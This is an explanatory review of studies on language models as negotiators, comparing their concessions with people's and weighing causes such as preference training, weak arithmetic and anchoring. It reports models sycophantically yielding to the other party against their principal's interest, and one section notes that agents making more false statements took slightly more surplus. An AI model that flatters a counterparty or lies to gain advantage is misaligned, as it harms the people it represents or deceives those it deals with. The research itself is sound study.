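### A rigid seller that gave everything away

To compare the timing of concessions, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer. The tanh function is S-shaped, so the curve can describe a negotiator who holds firm, concedes and then holds firm again. *d* is the centre of the offers, and *b* is half the total distance they move. The size of *a* sets how fast they move, and *c* helps to set when they move.

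Two measures come from this curve. *Burstiness* is the size of *a* multiplied by *b*, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations. It is high when a negotiator moves a long way in a short time. The *concession-rigidity index* is

1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*),

where *T* is the number of turns. The term 1.32/|*a*| is the length of the steepest stretch of the curve, in which the offers cover 58% of their total distance. (The derivation printed in the paper would give 1.76 instead of 1.32, but 1.32 is correct for the stretch between the two sharpest bends.) An index near 1 means that most of the conceding happened in a brief burst, and an index near 0 means that it was spread evenly over the talks.

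Human sellers scored 0.72 for rigidity over an average of 5.6 turns, so they made their steepest concessions over about 1.6 turns (0.28 × 5.6). GPT-4o-mini's sellers were slightly more rigid, at 0.74, with a steepest stretch of about 1.4 turns, but they still sold at $225,000. The index measures when a negotiator concedes, not how much, so a seller can score high for rigidity by standing firm for most of the talks and then giving up everything in one burst.

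The opposite error, mistaking firmness for concession, is also possible. Shah and colleagues read the GPT-4.1-mini buyers' score of 0.008 as a sign of "over-compliance", but the index is also low when offers barely change. These buyers' offers centred on $225,000 and the typical sale closed at that price, so they can hardly have conceded anything.

The comparison with people is also unreliable here because Shah and colleagues define the "anchor" first as the centre of the curve and later as the opening offer. The human anchors are $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If those were opening offers, the buyers would have started by offering more than the sellers were asking. Heddaya and colleagues in fact recorded early bids as low as $170,000 and early demands as high as $270,000. The figures therefore don't support the claim that models open at the edges of the bargaining range while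 people open near the middle.

The fits are also unreliable, because the models' talks lasted about five turns and a curve with four adjustable parameters can pass close to almost any five offers. For people who typed numbers, Shah and colleagues report an average of 5.1 turns, but Heddaya and colleagues counted 29. Shah and colleagues must have counted differently or left something out. The agreed prices are much better evidence than the measures of timing.

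### When the buyer gives way

Shah and colleagues then ran six scenarios in which they gave one or both sides a strong bargaining position, with good alternatives and no hurry, or a weak one. They ran each scenario with and without the description of the house and the prices of similar homes nearby.

Adding the description, a paragraph about hardwood floors and local sales, raised GPT-4.1-mini's median price from $225,000 in all six scenarios to between $230,000 and $233,800. With the description, GPT-4o-mini stayed at $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's prices ranged from $231,000 to $235,000 across both versions, so its buyers gave away most of the surplus.

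The strength of each side's position did little to move prices in the direction one would expect. With the description included, o4-mini sold a sought-after house for $226,300 when the seller was in no hurry, but the price was $235,000 when the seller was desperate to sell in a recession. A strong buyer, with other houses to choose from, also paid $235,000, its absolute limit.

These scenarios have no human baseline, but they weaken any general claim that models concede easily when selling. The same model could give away nearly everything as a seller under one prompt and most of the surplus as a buyer under another.

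### Generous trades with coloured chips

Generosity can be harder to see in a market with several traders. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models in a three-player trading game.

Each player starts with ten chips of each colour, and the game uses two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. The players do not talk to each other. They take turns proposing trades, such as five blue chips for five green ones, and each makes three proposals. The other two players separately accept or refuse, and if both accept, the computer picks one at random to make the trade. A player's surplus is the increase in the value of their chips.

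Suppose Ann values blue chips at $0.20 and Ben values them at $0.90, while both value green chips at $0.50. If Ann gives Ben five blue chips for five green ones, she gains $1.50 and he gains $2.00. If she gives him eight blue chips for the same five green ones, her gain falls to $0.90 and his rises to $4.70. Ann concedes far too much for her own interest in the second trade, but the total surplus rises from $3.50 to $5.60 because more blue chips go to the player who values them more.

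Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games and were paid according to their surplus. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of only GPT-4o or only Gemini 1.5 Pro, both May 2024 versions. They also wrote a *Bayesian agent*, a program that lists the values the other players might have, removes those that conflict with each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. The table gives each group's total surplus as a percentage of the most that any reallocation could achieve without leaving a player worse off.

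| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade* | Chips offered per chip requested* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

*Accepted trades in the three-colour game.

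GPT-4o and people earned about the same total surplus, and the differences were well within chance. But as a proposer, GPT-4o kept only about a third as much per accepted trade as people did. Qian and colleagues call this a "concessionary posture". Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted these offers.

The total can't show this generosity because it adds up everyone's gains. When all three players are the same model, each can expect to get back what it gives away as a proposer when another copy proposes. A firm that sent GPT-4o into a market of less generous traders couldn't count on that. Whether people conceded too much depends on the standard, since they kept far more than GPT-4o but far less than the Bayesian agents, which earned the most even though other players often refused their proposals.

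Some of the apparent generosity may be due to poor arithmetic. When people drafted a proposal, the screen showed what their chips would be worth if it was accepted, but the models had to work this out themselves. Their prompt forbade trades that lost money, yet in the two-colour game Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of $0.31 on each of its accepted proposals.

Arithmetic errors could also distort the averages, since other players will refuse mistakes that favour the proposer and accept ones that favour themselves. That would make the refused proposals look much better for the proposer than the accepted ones. In the three-colour game, though, GPT-4o asked for little even in its refused proposals, which would have earned it $0.35 on average, compared with $1.83 for people's.

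Qian and colleagues also found many cases in which GPT-4o traded too early, giving up chips it later needed for a better offer. They also tried having each model draft several proposals and choose among them in a second call. With this change, GPT-4o's share of the possible surplus in the three-colour game rose from 62% to 64%, a difference that could easily be chance. But total surplus is a poor measure of whether the second call made GPT-4o's proposals less generous.

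Not every model made generous offers. About 90% of the proposals by two smaller models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, swapped one chip for one of another colour. These trades rarely lost the proposer money or earned much, and both models did worse than people overall.

### More deals, less evenly divided

The third comparison is set in a supply chain. *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models played suppliers and retailers. Each pair had to agree on a wholesale price and an order size before either side knew how much customers would buy. The order size largely determines the total profit, and the wholesale price divides it between them. The researchers compared the results with those from an earlier experiment of the same design with people.

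The models bargained much as people did, using simple rules to decide when to make an offer and when to concede, but they were more inclined to agree. Kirshner and colleagues attribute this to a "myopic view that any agreement is better than no agreement". The view is myopic because refusing an offer may bring a better one in the next round.

More agreement made the models' supply chains more efficient than those run by people. Nguyen and colleagues, citing this work, say that the gain in efficiency came with a loss of equity, meaning an even division of the profit. Suppose ten possible deals are each worth $100. If people close eight and split the profit equally, suppliers and retailers get $400 each. If models close all ten but suppliers keep only 35%, total profit rises from $800 to $1,000, while the suppliers' profit falls from $400 to $350.

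In the experiments, too, suppliers got a smaller share of the profit when their production costs were high. The share shrank for people but especially for models, which tended to accept less profitable terms. Kirshner and colleagues don't give the size of the difference in their summary, so this result is better evidence of the direction of the models' error than of its size.

Models can agree often without agreeing quickly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) set up a different supply-chain negotiation, in which the buyer knew the likely demand and the seller didn't. Models reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for a theoretically rational pair. The least capable group of models accepted contracts worse than no deal in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the more capable groups.

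### Bargaining against a copy

A price of $225,000 between two copies of a model can't tell us how soft the seller is. Suppose the seller gives away *S* dollars more than an even split would require, and the buyer gives away *B* dollars more. The price is then

$230,000 − *S* + *B*.

At a price of $225,000, *S* is $5,000 larger than *B*. The seller may have conceded $5,000 too much to a neutral buyer, or it may have conceded $2,000 too much to a buyer that conceded $3,000 too little (*B* = −$3,000). Matches against other opponents would help to distinguish these cases. When Liang and Xu paired models from different companies and swapped which one was selling, the division of the surplus changed by 7 to 18 percentage points.

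This limits what each experiment can show about the four faults. In the house sale, the clearest fault is that sellers dropped to their limit, or revealed it, too early and in too large a step. They may also have opened too weakly, but the confused definition of the anchor makes that uncertain. The median prices don't show that sellers accepted less than $225,000.

The chip game is better evidence of weak opening offers, because each proposal is a fresh offer and GPT-4o's were generous from the start. It also shows models trading too early and Gemini 1.5 Pro proposing terms worse than no deal. It provides little evidence about the size of successive concessions, since players don't have to keep haggling over the same trade. The suppliers in Kirshner and colleagues' study settled too readily, which could come from early concessions, large ones or both.

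None of the three can show how much a person would have gained by bargaining with the same models, or whether a person would have conceded anything in return for the models' generosity. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, describe the evidence as mixed on whether negotiations work the same way between people, between models, and between people and models. Qian and colleagues suspect that people will demand more once they realise a model is generous. If they are right, tests between copies of a model understate how much a generous model would lose to people.

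## Do stronger models still concede too much?

Shah and colleagues concluded from the house-price experiment that bargaining does not improve as models get better. But they compared only four small OpenAI models, which is a narrow range in which to look for improvement. Tests of more varied models, such as the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, have found large differences. (DebtBench is a partial exception, since its reasoning models often closed fewer deals than comparable ordinary ones.)

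*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), which proposes using a model as a neutral go-between, still repeats the older claim that models bargaining with people concede where a person would hold out. It cites the chip-trading game as evidence, but no model bargained with a person in that game, and the generous models dated from May 2024.

### Business students against GPT-5

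In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had people negotiate against a strong model. They used six exercises, each with up to six rounds of free-form messages between the two sides.

| Exercise | What the two sides negotiate | Who negotiates |
|---|---|---|
| Main Street | Price of a small property | Students against GPT-5 |
| Hire Talent | Terms of a job offer | Students against GPT-5, and models against other models |
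| SnyderMed | Terms of a job offer | Students against students, and models against copies of themselves |
| Service Quote | Price of a contractor's work | Models against other models |
| IP License | An upfront payment, and a bonus if a regulator approves the invention | Models against other models |
| Site Purchase | Sale of a site whose future use the two sides can't agree on | Models against copies of themselves |

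Zhu and colleagues used Site Purchase to screen models. The buyer insists on using the site freely and the seller insists on keeping its present use, so no price can suit both. Of the 326 models they started with, 232 responded reliably. They ran each of these six times and kept the 149 that walked away every time. The other 83, more than a third, did not walk away in at least one run, which suggests that many models then on the market would sometimes accept a deal they should refuse. Only 20 of the 149 then reached a valid deal in all six runs of SnyderMed. They dropped slow, unstable and near-duplicate models, added some newly released ones, and ended with 13.

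For Main Street, 89 students in the last class of a negotiation course each tried to sell the property to GPT-5. The two sides' limits were $200,000 apart, and 82 sessions ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues analysed 68 of those deals, chosen so that GPT-5 spoke first in half and had a scaffold in half.

By the human standard, GPT-5 did not concede too much. It took 60.3% of the surplus, and the students took 39.7%, which left them about $20,500 short of the $100,000 they would have received in an even split. GPT-5's share was 58.1% without the scaffold and 62.4% with it. If the two sides had been equally strong, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance about 2% of the time without the scaffold and less than 0.01% of the time with it (two-sided Wilcoxon tests).

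Their roles may explain part of the gap, because GPT-5 always bought and the students always sold. Zhu and colleagues report no Main Street talks between two students and none with GPT-5 as the seller, so they can't rule out that the exercise favours buyers. The students also had little to gain from a better price. They received course credit and feedback, and completing a deal on any terms entered them in a $200 lottery. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 74 experiments in which payment made little difference to average behaviour in bargaining, but a prize for closing is an odd incentive in a test of how much people concede.

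The result was closer in Hire Talent, where students coached on how to trade one term for another played either the recruiter or the candidate in 55 sessions. GPT-5 always had the scaffold. In a balanced set of 40 deals, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%. A gap this large would arise by chance about 27% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the students' share is 44.5% to 62.9%, which rules out a very large advantage for either side but not a moderate one for the students.

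### A good deal for both sides can still be a bad deal for one

The comparison between pairs of students and pairs of copies of each model measures how much value the two sides create together, not how they divide it. In SnyderMed, 23 pairs of students reached deals worth an average of 87.4% of the highest possible joint surplus. When negotiating with copies of themselves, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while six models did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model.

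These scores measure *value creation*, meaning how much the two sides gain in total. Suppose a later start date is worth $3,000 to a candidate and costs the employer $1,000. Agreeing to it adds $2,000 to the total. If the candidate then accepts $10,000 less in salary, the employer gains what the candidate loses, so the total doesn't change. A model could therefore concede everything on salary and still get a perfect score.

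Negotiations between different models show which ones concede. Each of the 13 models negotiated with each of the others six times in each role. The table gives the results for seven of these models without the scaffold.

| Model | Joint surplus with a copy of itself | Own share when only price is at stake | Own share when several terms are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 63.1% | 55.7% |
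| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2% | 41.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 52.0% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 44.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 took the largest share of any model when there were several terms to trade, but it was one of the weakest at haggling over a price. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5 but took a much smaller share than GPT-5 on price, and no more than the older GPT-4.1. Shah and colleagues were therefore right that a newer model does not necessarily haggle better, but wrong to suggest that models hardly differ.

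Better arithmetic didn't lead to much better deals either. In the exercises with several terms, GPT-5.2 always calculated the value of its own deal correctly, while GPT-4.1 did so only 5.4% of the time, yet GPT-5.2's share was less than four percentage points higher. Lying seems to have helped a little. Negotiators that made more false statements than their opponents, as counted by another language model from the transcripts, tended to take slightly more of the surplus.

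### A scaffold that tracks and plans

The scaffold in *PieArena* adds two private steps before each message. In the first, a *state tracker* records both sides' offers, the best package the other side has proposed so far, and where the other side has held firm or given way. The tracker also estimates which terms the other side cares about most and marks each estimate as stated or guessed.

A *strategic planner* then sets a goal for the round and drafts an offer. It is prompted to open ambitiously, to trade terms that matter little to its side for ones that matter more, and to resist any proposal worse than the other side's best so far. If the current offer is good enough, it plans to accept. The model sees both notes when it writes its message, but nothing checks the message before it is sent.

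Zhu and colleagues report that the scaffold helped weaker models a lot and the strongest ones very little. Six of the 13 models created significantly more joint surplus with it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, rose from 80.0% to 90.3% of the maximum. GPT-5 rose only from 96.0% to 97.0%, but it had at most four points to gain.

These averages leave out negotiations that ended without a valid agreement. Zhu and colleagues define the joint surplus of a failed negotiation as zero, and the last two columns below cover all 20 attempts using that rule.

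| Model | Joint surplus per deal, without → with scaffold | Deals in 20 attempts | Joint surplus per attempt, without scaffold | Joint surplus per attempt, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% → 90.3% | 19 → 20 | 76% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% → 93.4% | 18 → 18 | 76% | 84% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% → 89.1% | 16 → 16 | 65% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% → 89.5% | 18 → 16 | 72% | 72% |
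| Grok-3 | 85.4% → 96.2% | 19 → 15 | 81% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% → 86.0% | 20 → 12 | 75% | 52% |

Counted this way, only three of the six models that improved still show a gain. Some of the missing deals may be cases where the two sides agreed but wrote down different terms. With 20 attempts per model, only Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from 20 deals to 12 is hard to explain by chance. Still, a firm that had to choose would want to know that getting better deals may mean closing fewer of them.

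To separate the effects of the scaffold's two parts, Zhu and colleagues ran 12 of the models with the state tracker alone. Three improved significantly, compared with six with both the tracker and the planner. The planner seems to account for Claude Opus 4.5's improvement, since the tracker alone barely helped it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved significantly with the tracker alone but not with both parts. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the planner alone.

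There is much less evidence that the scaffold makes a model concede less. In the negotiations between different models, either both sides had the scaffold or neither did, so it couldn't raise the average share above half. The only direct test is Main Street, where GPT-5's share was 4.3 points higher with the scaffold. Chance alone would produce a gain of that size about 21% of the time, and GPT-5 was the model that least needed help with prices.

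The scaffold may even have made one model worse at refusing bad deals. In negotiations over several terms, GPT-4.1 accepted deals worse than its outside option 3.2% of the time without the scaffold and 10.4% with it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra notes give weaker models more to keep track of.

### Strong models in strong positions

Liang and Xu judged models against the theoretical standard instead of the human one. In their supply-chain negotiations, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The study included 9,840 negotiations and nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

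Each side in this game has a *discount factor*, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each extra round. If a deal comes one round later, a $100 profit is worth $90 to a party with a factor of 0.9 but only $40 to a party with a factor of 0.4. Both sides know both factors, so a patient seller knows that an impatient buyer would lose too much by holding out.

The theoretical benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and each side uses the offers it sees to update its beliefs about what it can't see. When the seller's factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.4, the buyer should get about 13% of the surplus.

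When the strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, negotiated with one another, the patient side had the stronger position but conceded too much by the theoretical standard. Patient sellers left impatient buyers with 46.1% of the surplus. Patient buyers facing impatient sellers took 80.6%, below the theoretical share of 91.4%. People might well have done the same, given how often they meet halfway, but Liang and Xu ran no human comparison. The models' impatience was also only a number in a prompt, which may have influenced them less than having bills to pay would influence a firm.

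Outright bad deals tell a different story. The prompts told every model to reject contracts that would lose it money. When the models bargained with copies of themselves, each company's strongest model always obeyed. (Three of the 480 deals in which Qwen3-Max sold to another company's model did lose one side money.) The weakest group's failure rate of 19.2% hides large differences between its three models:

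- GPT-4o-mini: 36.2%
- Qwen2.5-14B: 20.0%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.9%

In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals between copies, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. In the rest, a seller agreed to a payment below its costs. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only two of the nine models that don't reason before they answer, but they were also the oldest, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason made its negotiations shorter but didn't change how the two sides divided the surplus.

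The stronger of two models from the same company conceded less. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini and measured the buyer's share of the surplus.

| Seller | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, a firm that sold through GPT-5-mini gave up 14 points more than one that sold through GPT-5.2. When the two models negotiated with each other, GPT-5.2 held out longer as the seller and earned $931 on average, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini in that role.

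A model's strength poorly predicted how well it bargained against models from other companies. Qwen3-Max took 91.4% of the surplus when buying from a copy of itself, mostly because the copy conceded easily as a seller. It took 61.2% when buying from Gemini 3 Pro and kept 21.0% when selling to it.

Model strength had more effect on the size of the joint surplus than on how the two sides divided it. The discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the experimental settings could explain, and model strength accounted for 8%. The strongest group achieved 98.9% of the possible joint surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest. But the strongest group took longer to agree, and both groups achieved about 65% once Liang and Xu deducted the value lost to delay.

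### Paying for a better bargainer

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

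That market used only Claude Opus 4.5. To compare models, Anthropic ran three more markets with the same people and goods. One used only Opus, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. A regression on all 782 deals in the four markets compared prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. An Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer could therefore expect $5.13 more than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer, or about a quarter of the average price of $20.05.

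In *Project Deal*, an Opus seller got $65 for a broken folding bike and a Haiku seller got $38, with the same owner and the same buyer. In one sale of the bike between two Opus agents, the seller suggested $75, the buyer offered $55, and they split the difference. That doesn't look like tough bargaining, and Opus 4.5 was one of the weaker hagglers in *PieArena*. *Project Deal* therefore shows that Haiku gave away more than Opus, but it doesn't show that Opus bargained as well as its owners would have. Because the deals weren't random, some of Opus's advantage may also have come from finding better opportunities, as Anthropic notes.

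The employees barely noticed the difference. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't reliably help. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance.

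### How recent is the evidence?

The newest models with published bargaining results were tested in *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, August 2026). Each of the 18 models ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times over, and haggled with suppliers over stock. A fixed program, adapted from Zhang and colleagues' program, sets the suppliers' prices and concedes less to a buyer that concedes quickly.

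Fan and colleagues scored each model on how far it pushed the price down from the public reference price toward the supplier's hidden minimum. The shop can resell the item at the reference price. One supplier opened at ¥150 for an item with a reference price of ¥200 and a minimum of ¥101. The last column shows what each model's average score would mean for that item.

| Buyer | Share of the range won | Equivalent price |
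|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.1% | ¥120 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7% | ¥123 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.2% | ¥124 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | ¥134 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | ¥135 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.9% | ¥136 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.6% | ¥141 |
| Accepting the opening price | About 50% | ¥150 |

Even these models left a good deal of money with the suppliers. A buyer can't know the hidden minimum, so nobody should expect a score of 100%, but most of the 18 models won less than half of what was available below the opening price. The three with the best scores never accepted a supplier's first price, while Kimi K2.6 did so most often and came last. Progress wasn't steady, since Claude Opus 4.8 gave back nearly all of the improvement that Opus 4.7 had made over Opus 4.6. (Fan and most of the team work for Alibaba, whose own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came fourth of the 18 on this measure, with 71.3%.)

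Most models also failed to build on prices they had already negotiated. Fan and colleagues compared each repeat order with the lowest price the model had previously got from that supplier for the same item. They then repeated the comparison with each model's prices in random order. A model that learned from experience would do better in the actual order than in the random one, but 16 of the 18 did worse. The models may have forgotten what they once paid, because a long simulated year overflows their working memory and they made little use of the notes they could keep.

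A recent study may not test the strongest models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) reported that nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons in a freight market to the two strongest conventional bargaining programs, and won none. But these were open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single workstation, and they included the older Llama 3.3. One DeepSeek model secured a shipment in only 2.5% of cases because its answers took longer than the 90 seconds allowed.

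No published negotiation test appears to cover GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the bargaining evidence ends with the generation of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the experiments with human opponents, the strongest model was the older GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

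## Why would a language model give too much away?

A firm that wants a tougher negotiator needs to know why its model concedes too much. A calculator may stop the model from miscounting profit, but it won't help if the cause is a tendency to please the buyer. The table lists five possible causes.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to be agreeable | The model concedes more after this training than before, in any role | It is soft in one role and firm in the other |
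| Poor handling of numbers and limits | Errors in both directions, and fewer of them with better arithmetic | A model that calculates correctly still concedes too much |
| Anchoring on the other side's first figure | The price follows that figure even if the other side otherwise behaves the same | Changing only the first figure has no effect |
| Emotional pressure | The same demand wins more when it comes with anger or distress | The emotional wording has no effect |
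| Instructions with two goals | Leniency disappears along with the instruction to be lenient | People with the same instructions concede less |

### A reward for agreeing

Companies that build chatbots first train a *base model* to predict text. They then ask people which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of *preference training*.

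If the people judging a language model's answers prefer ones that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Researchers call this *sycophancy* when it sacrifices accuracy or good judgement. Several groups suspect that the same tendency makes models concede when they negotiate, and Anthropic said that its AI shopkeeper acted like a friend.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training has this effect. In an idealised version of the training,

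new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β*r*),

where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Suppose the van seller's base model accepts a low bid 30% of the time and holds out 70% of the time, and the reward model scores accepting one point higher. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of accepting by 2.72, so the seller now accepts 54% of the time. If the reward model scored accepting one point lower, the figure would fall to 14%. The same training can therefore make a model softer or firmer, depending on what the judges liked.

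The three researchers tested whether real reward models score agreement above correction, using questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Preference training can therefore reward yielding, but on most of these questions the corrections scored higher.

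These were questions of fact, and the model was talking to the user it serves. In a negotiation it serves the principal, but the person it might try to please is the other party. The model may mistake the other party for its principal, because the other party's messages can arrive where a user's messages normally go. The sample code in Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, puts them there.

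Models may also concede more readily on prices than on facts. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users pushed eight current models towards an answer for three turns, with the models' reasoning switched off. The models gave up easily checked facts in 1.3% of conversations but endorsed the user's personal choices in 77%. A reservation price is more like a fact, but a price inside the bargaining range is more like a personal choice, since the model can't look up the right answer and no rule forbids accepting. If the pattern carries over to negotiation, models should concede quickly and then stop at their reservation price, as Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did in *TERMS-Bench*.

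### Before and after training

The obvious test is to have a base model and its preference-trained version negotiate against the same opponent, but nobody appears to have published one. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) made the closest comparison in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, using 120 pairs of base and trained models. They gave each model records of games that people had played and measured how well the probability it assigned to accepting at each decision correlated with what the people did.

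In games about dividing a sum of money, the base model predicted people's behaviour better in 75 pairs and the trained model in 4. In price negotiations the count was 25 to 1. The researchers conclude that training pulls models towards behaviour that people approve of and away from the bluffing and retaliation that people engage in. The agreeableness explanation requires a change of this kind. But the predictions were scored by correlation, which doesn't measure the overall level of acceptance. A model that added 20 percentage points to every probability would get the same score, so the trained models could have been either more or less willing to accept offers than the base models.

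Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, started with a small Qwen model already trained as an assistant. As a buyer in a simulated marketplace, it opened at 95.6% of its reservation price on average, and 62% of its opening messages revealed its limit or budget. The researchers then trained it further, rewarding it for its share of the surplus. Its average opening offer fell to 36.1% of its limit, which it almost stopped revealing. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also reports aggressive opening offers after training that rewarded surplus.

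Hua and colleagues blame the models' earlier training as assistants for making them too open and too eager to agree. But they didn't test the Qwen model from before that training, so the model may never have learned to haggle. Training as an assistant doesn't rule out hard bargaining, since GPT-5.5, also a general-purpose assistant, captured 98.5% of the possible surplus on the same task, compared with 17.4% for the Qwen model before its extra training.

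A model can also become too eager to make deals without human judges. Bergemann and colleagues trained two open models to imitate good negotiations, then rewarded them based on the results of their own. Imitation made the models selective about deals, and the rewards biased them towards closing. Hua and colleagues found the reverse in a game about dividing camping supplies. Imitation raised the share of games in which their model conceded too much from 17.3% to 29.4%, while training on results lowered it to 13.6%. The effect seems to depend on which examples a model copies and which outcomes earn a reward.

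Other researchers have told models to be agreeable. In a refund negotiation in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable agents had given up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10% for most of the talks. Agreeableness can evidently lead a model to concede more, but the behavior of a model assigned a role in a prompt is weak evidence of what training does by default.

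Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, found only a marginal effect of prompted agreeableness in their role-plays. Their models also struggled to cooperate unless instructed to. Without that instruction, their success rate was 50–80% lower than with it, and 50–60% lower than the rates earlier studies reported for people. This counts somewhat against the idea that training makes models cooperative by default, but it doesn't show that these models bargained firmly, since talks can also fail because neither side spots a good deal.

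### Numbers, limits and foresight

A reservation price in a prompt is only text. Nothing in the model itself prevents it from agreeing to a worse price or telling the buyer its limit.

Auctions can reveal a model's trouble with numbers when there is nobody to please. Albayaydh and Zhao had models submit sealed bids for an item. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The item was worth 90 to the bidder who valued it most. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 auctions. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 only once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. It couldn't see rival bids or hear any arguments, so neither sycophancy nor anchoring on a rival's bid explains why it offered 100. It also bid too low as well as too high, as predicted in the table.

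Poor arithmetic explains less about stronger models, since GPT-5.2's accurate sums barely improved its deals in *PieArena*. It also doesn't explain one purchase by the Qwen model that Hua and colleagues started from. The model had a target price of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209 but paid the full $275.

The Qwen model may have conceded too much because it was poor at predicting the other side's moves. When Hua and colleagues tested it, it correctly inferred what the other side wanted 62% of the time and what the other side would do next about 54% of the time. Among the versions they trained, those that predicted the next move better also negotiated better, while skill at inferring wants made little difference. A seller who can't tell whether a buyer is about to walk away can't easily judge when to hold out, and may concede to be safe.

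### The first figure on the table

*Anchoring* is the pull of an initial number on later judgements. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 161 items from a set of Craigslist negotiations. The same model played buyer and seller, each with its own target price. In the first condition, the seller had no special instruction. In the second, the seller was instructed to open above its target, and in the third, the buyer was also warned about this tactic. The researchers ran each item twice per condition with different personalities, for 322 negotiations in each condition.

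They report the results as utilities, but their formula also gives the average price. In this table, 0% is the buyer's target price and 100% is the seller's.

| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
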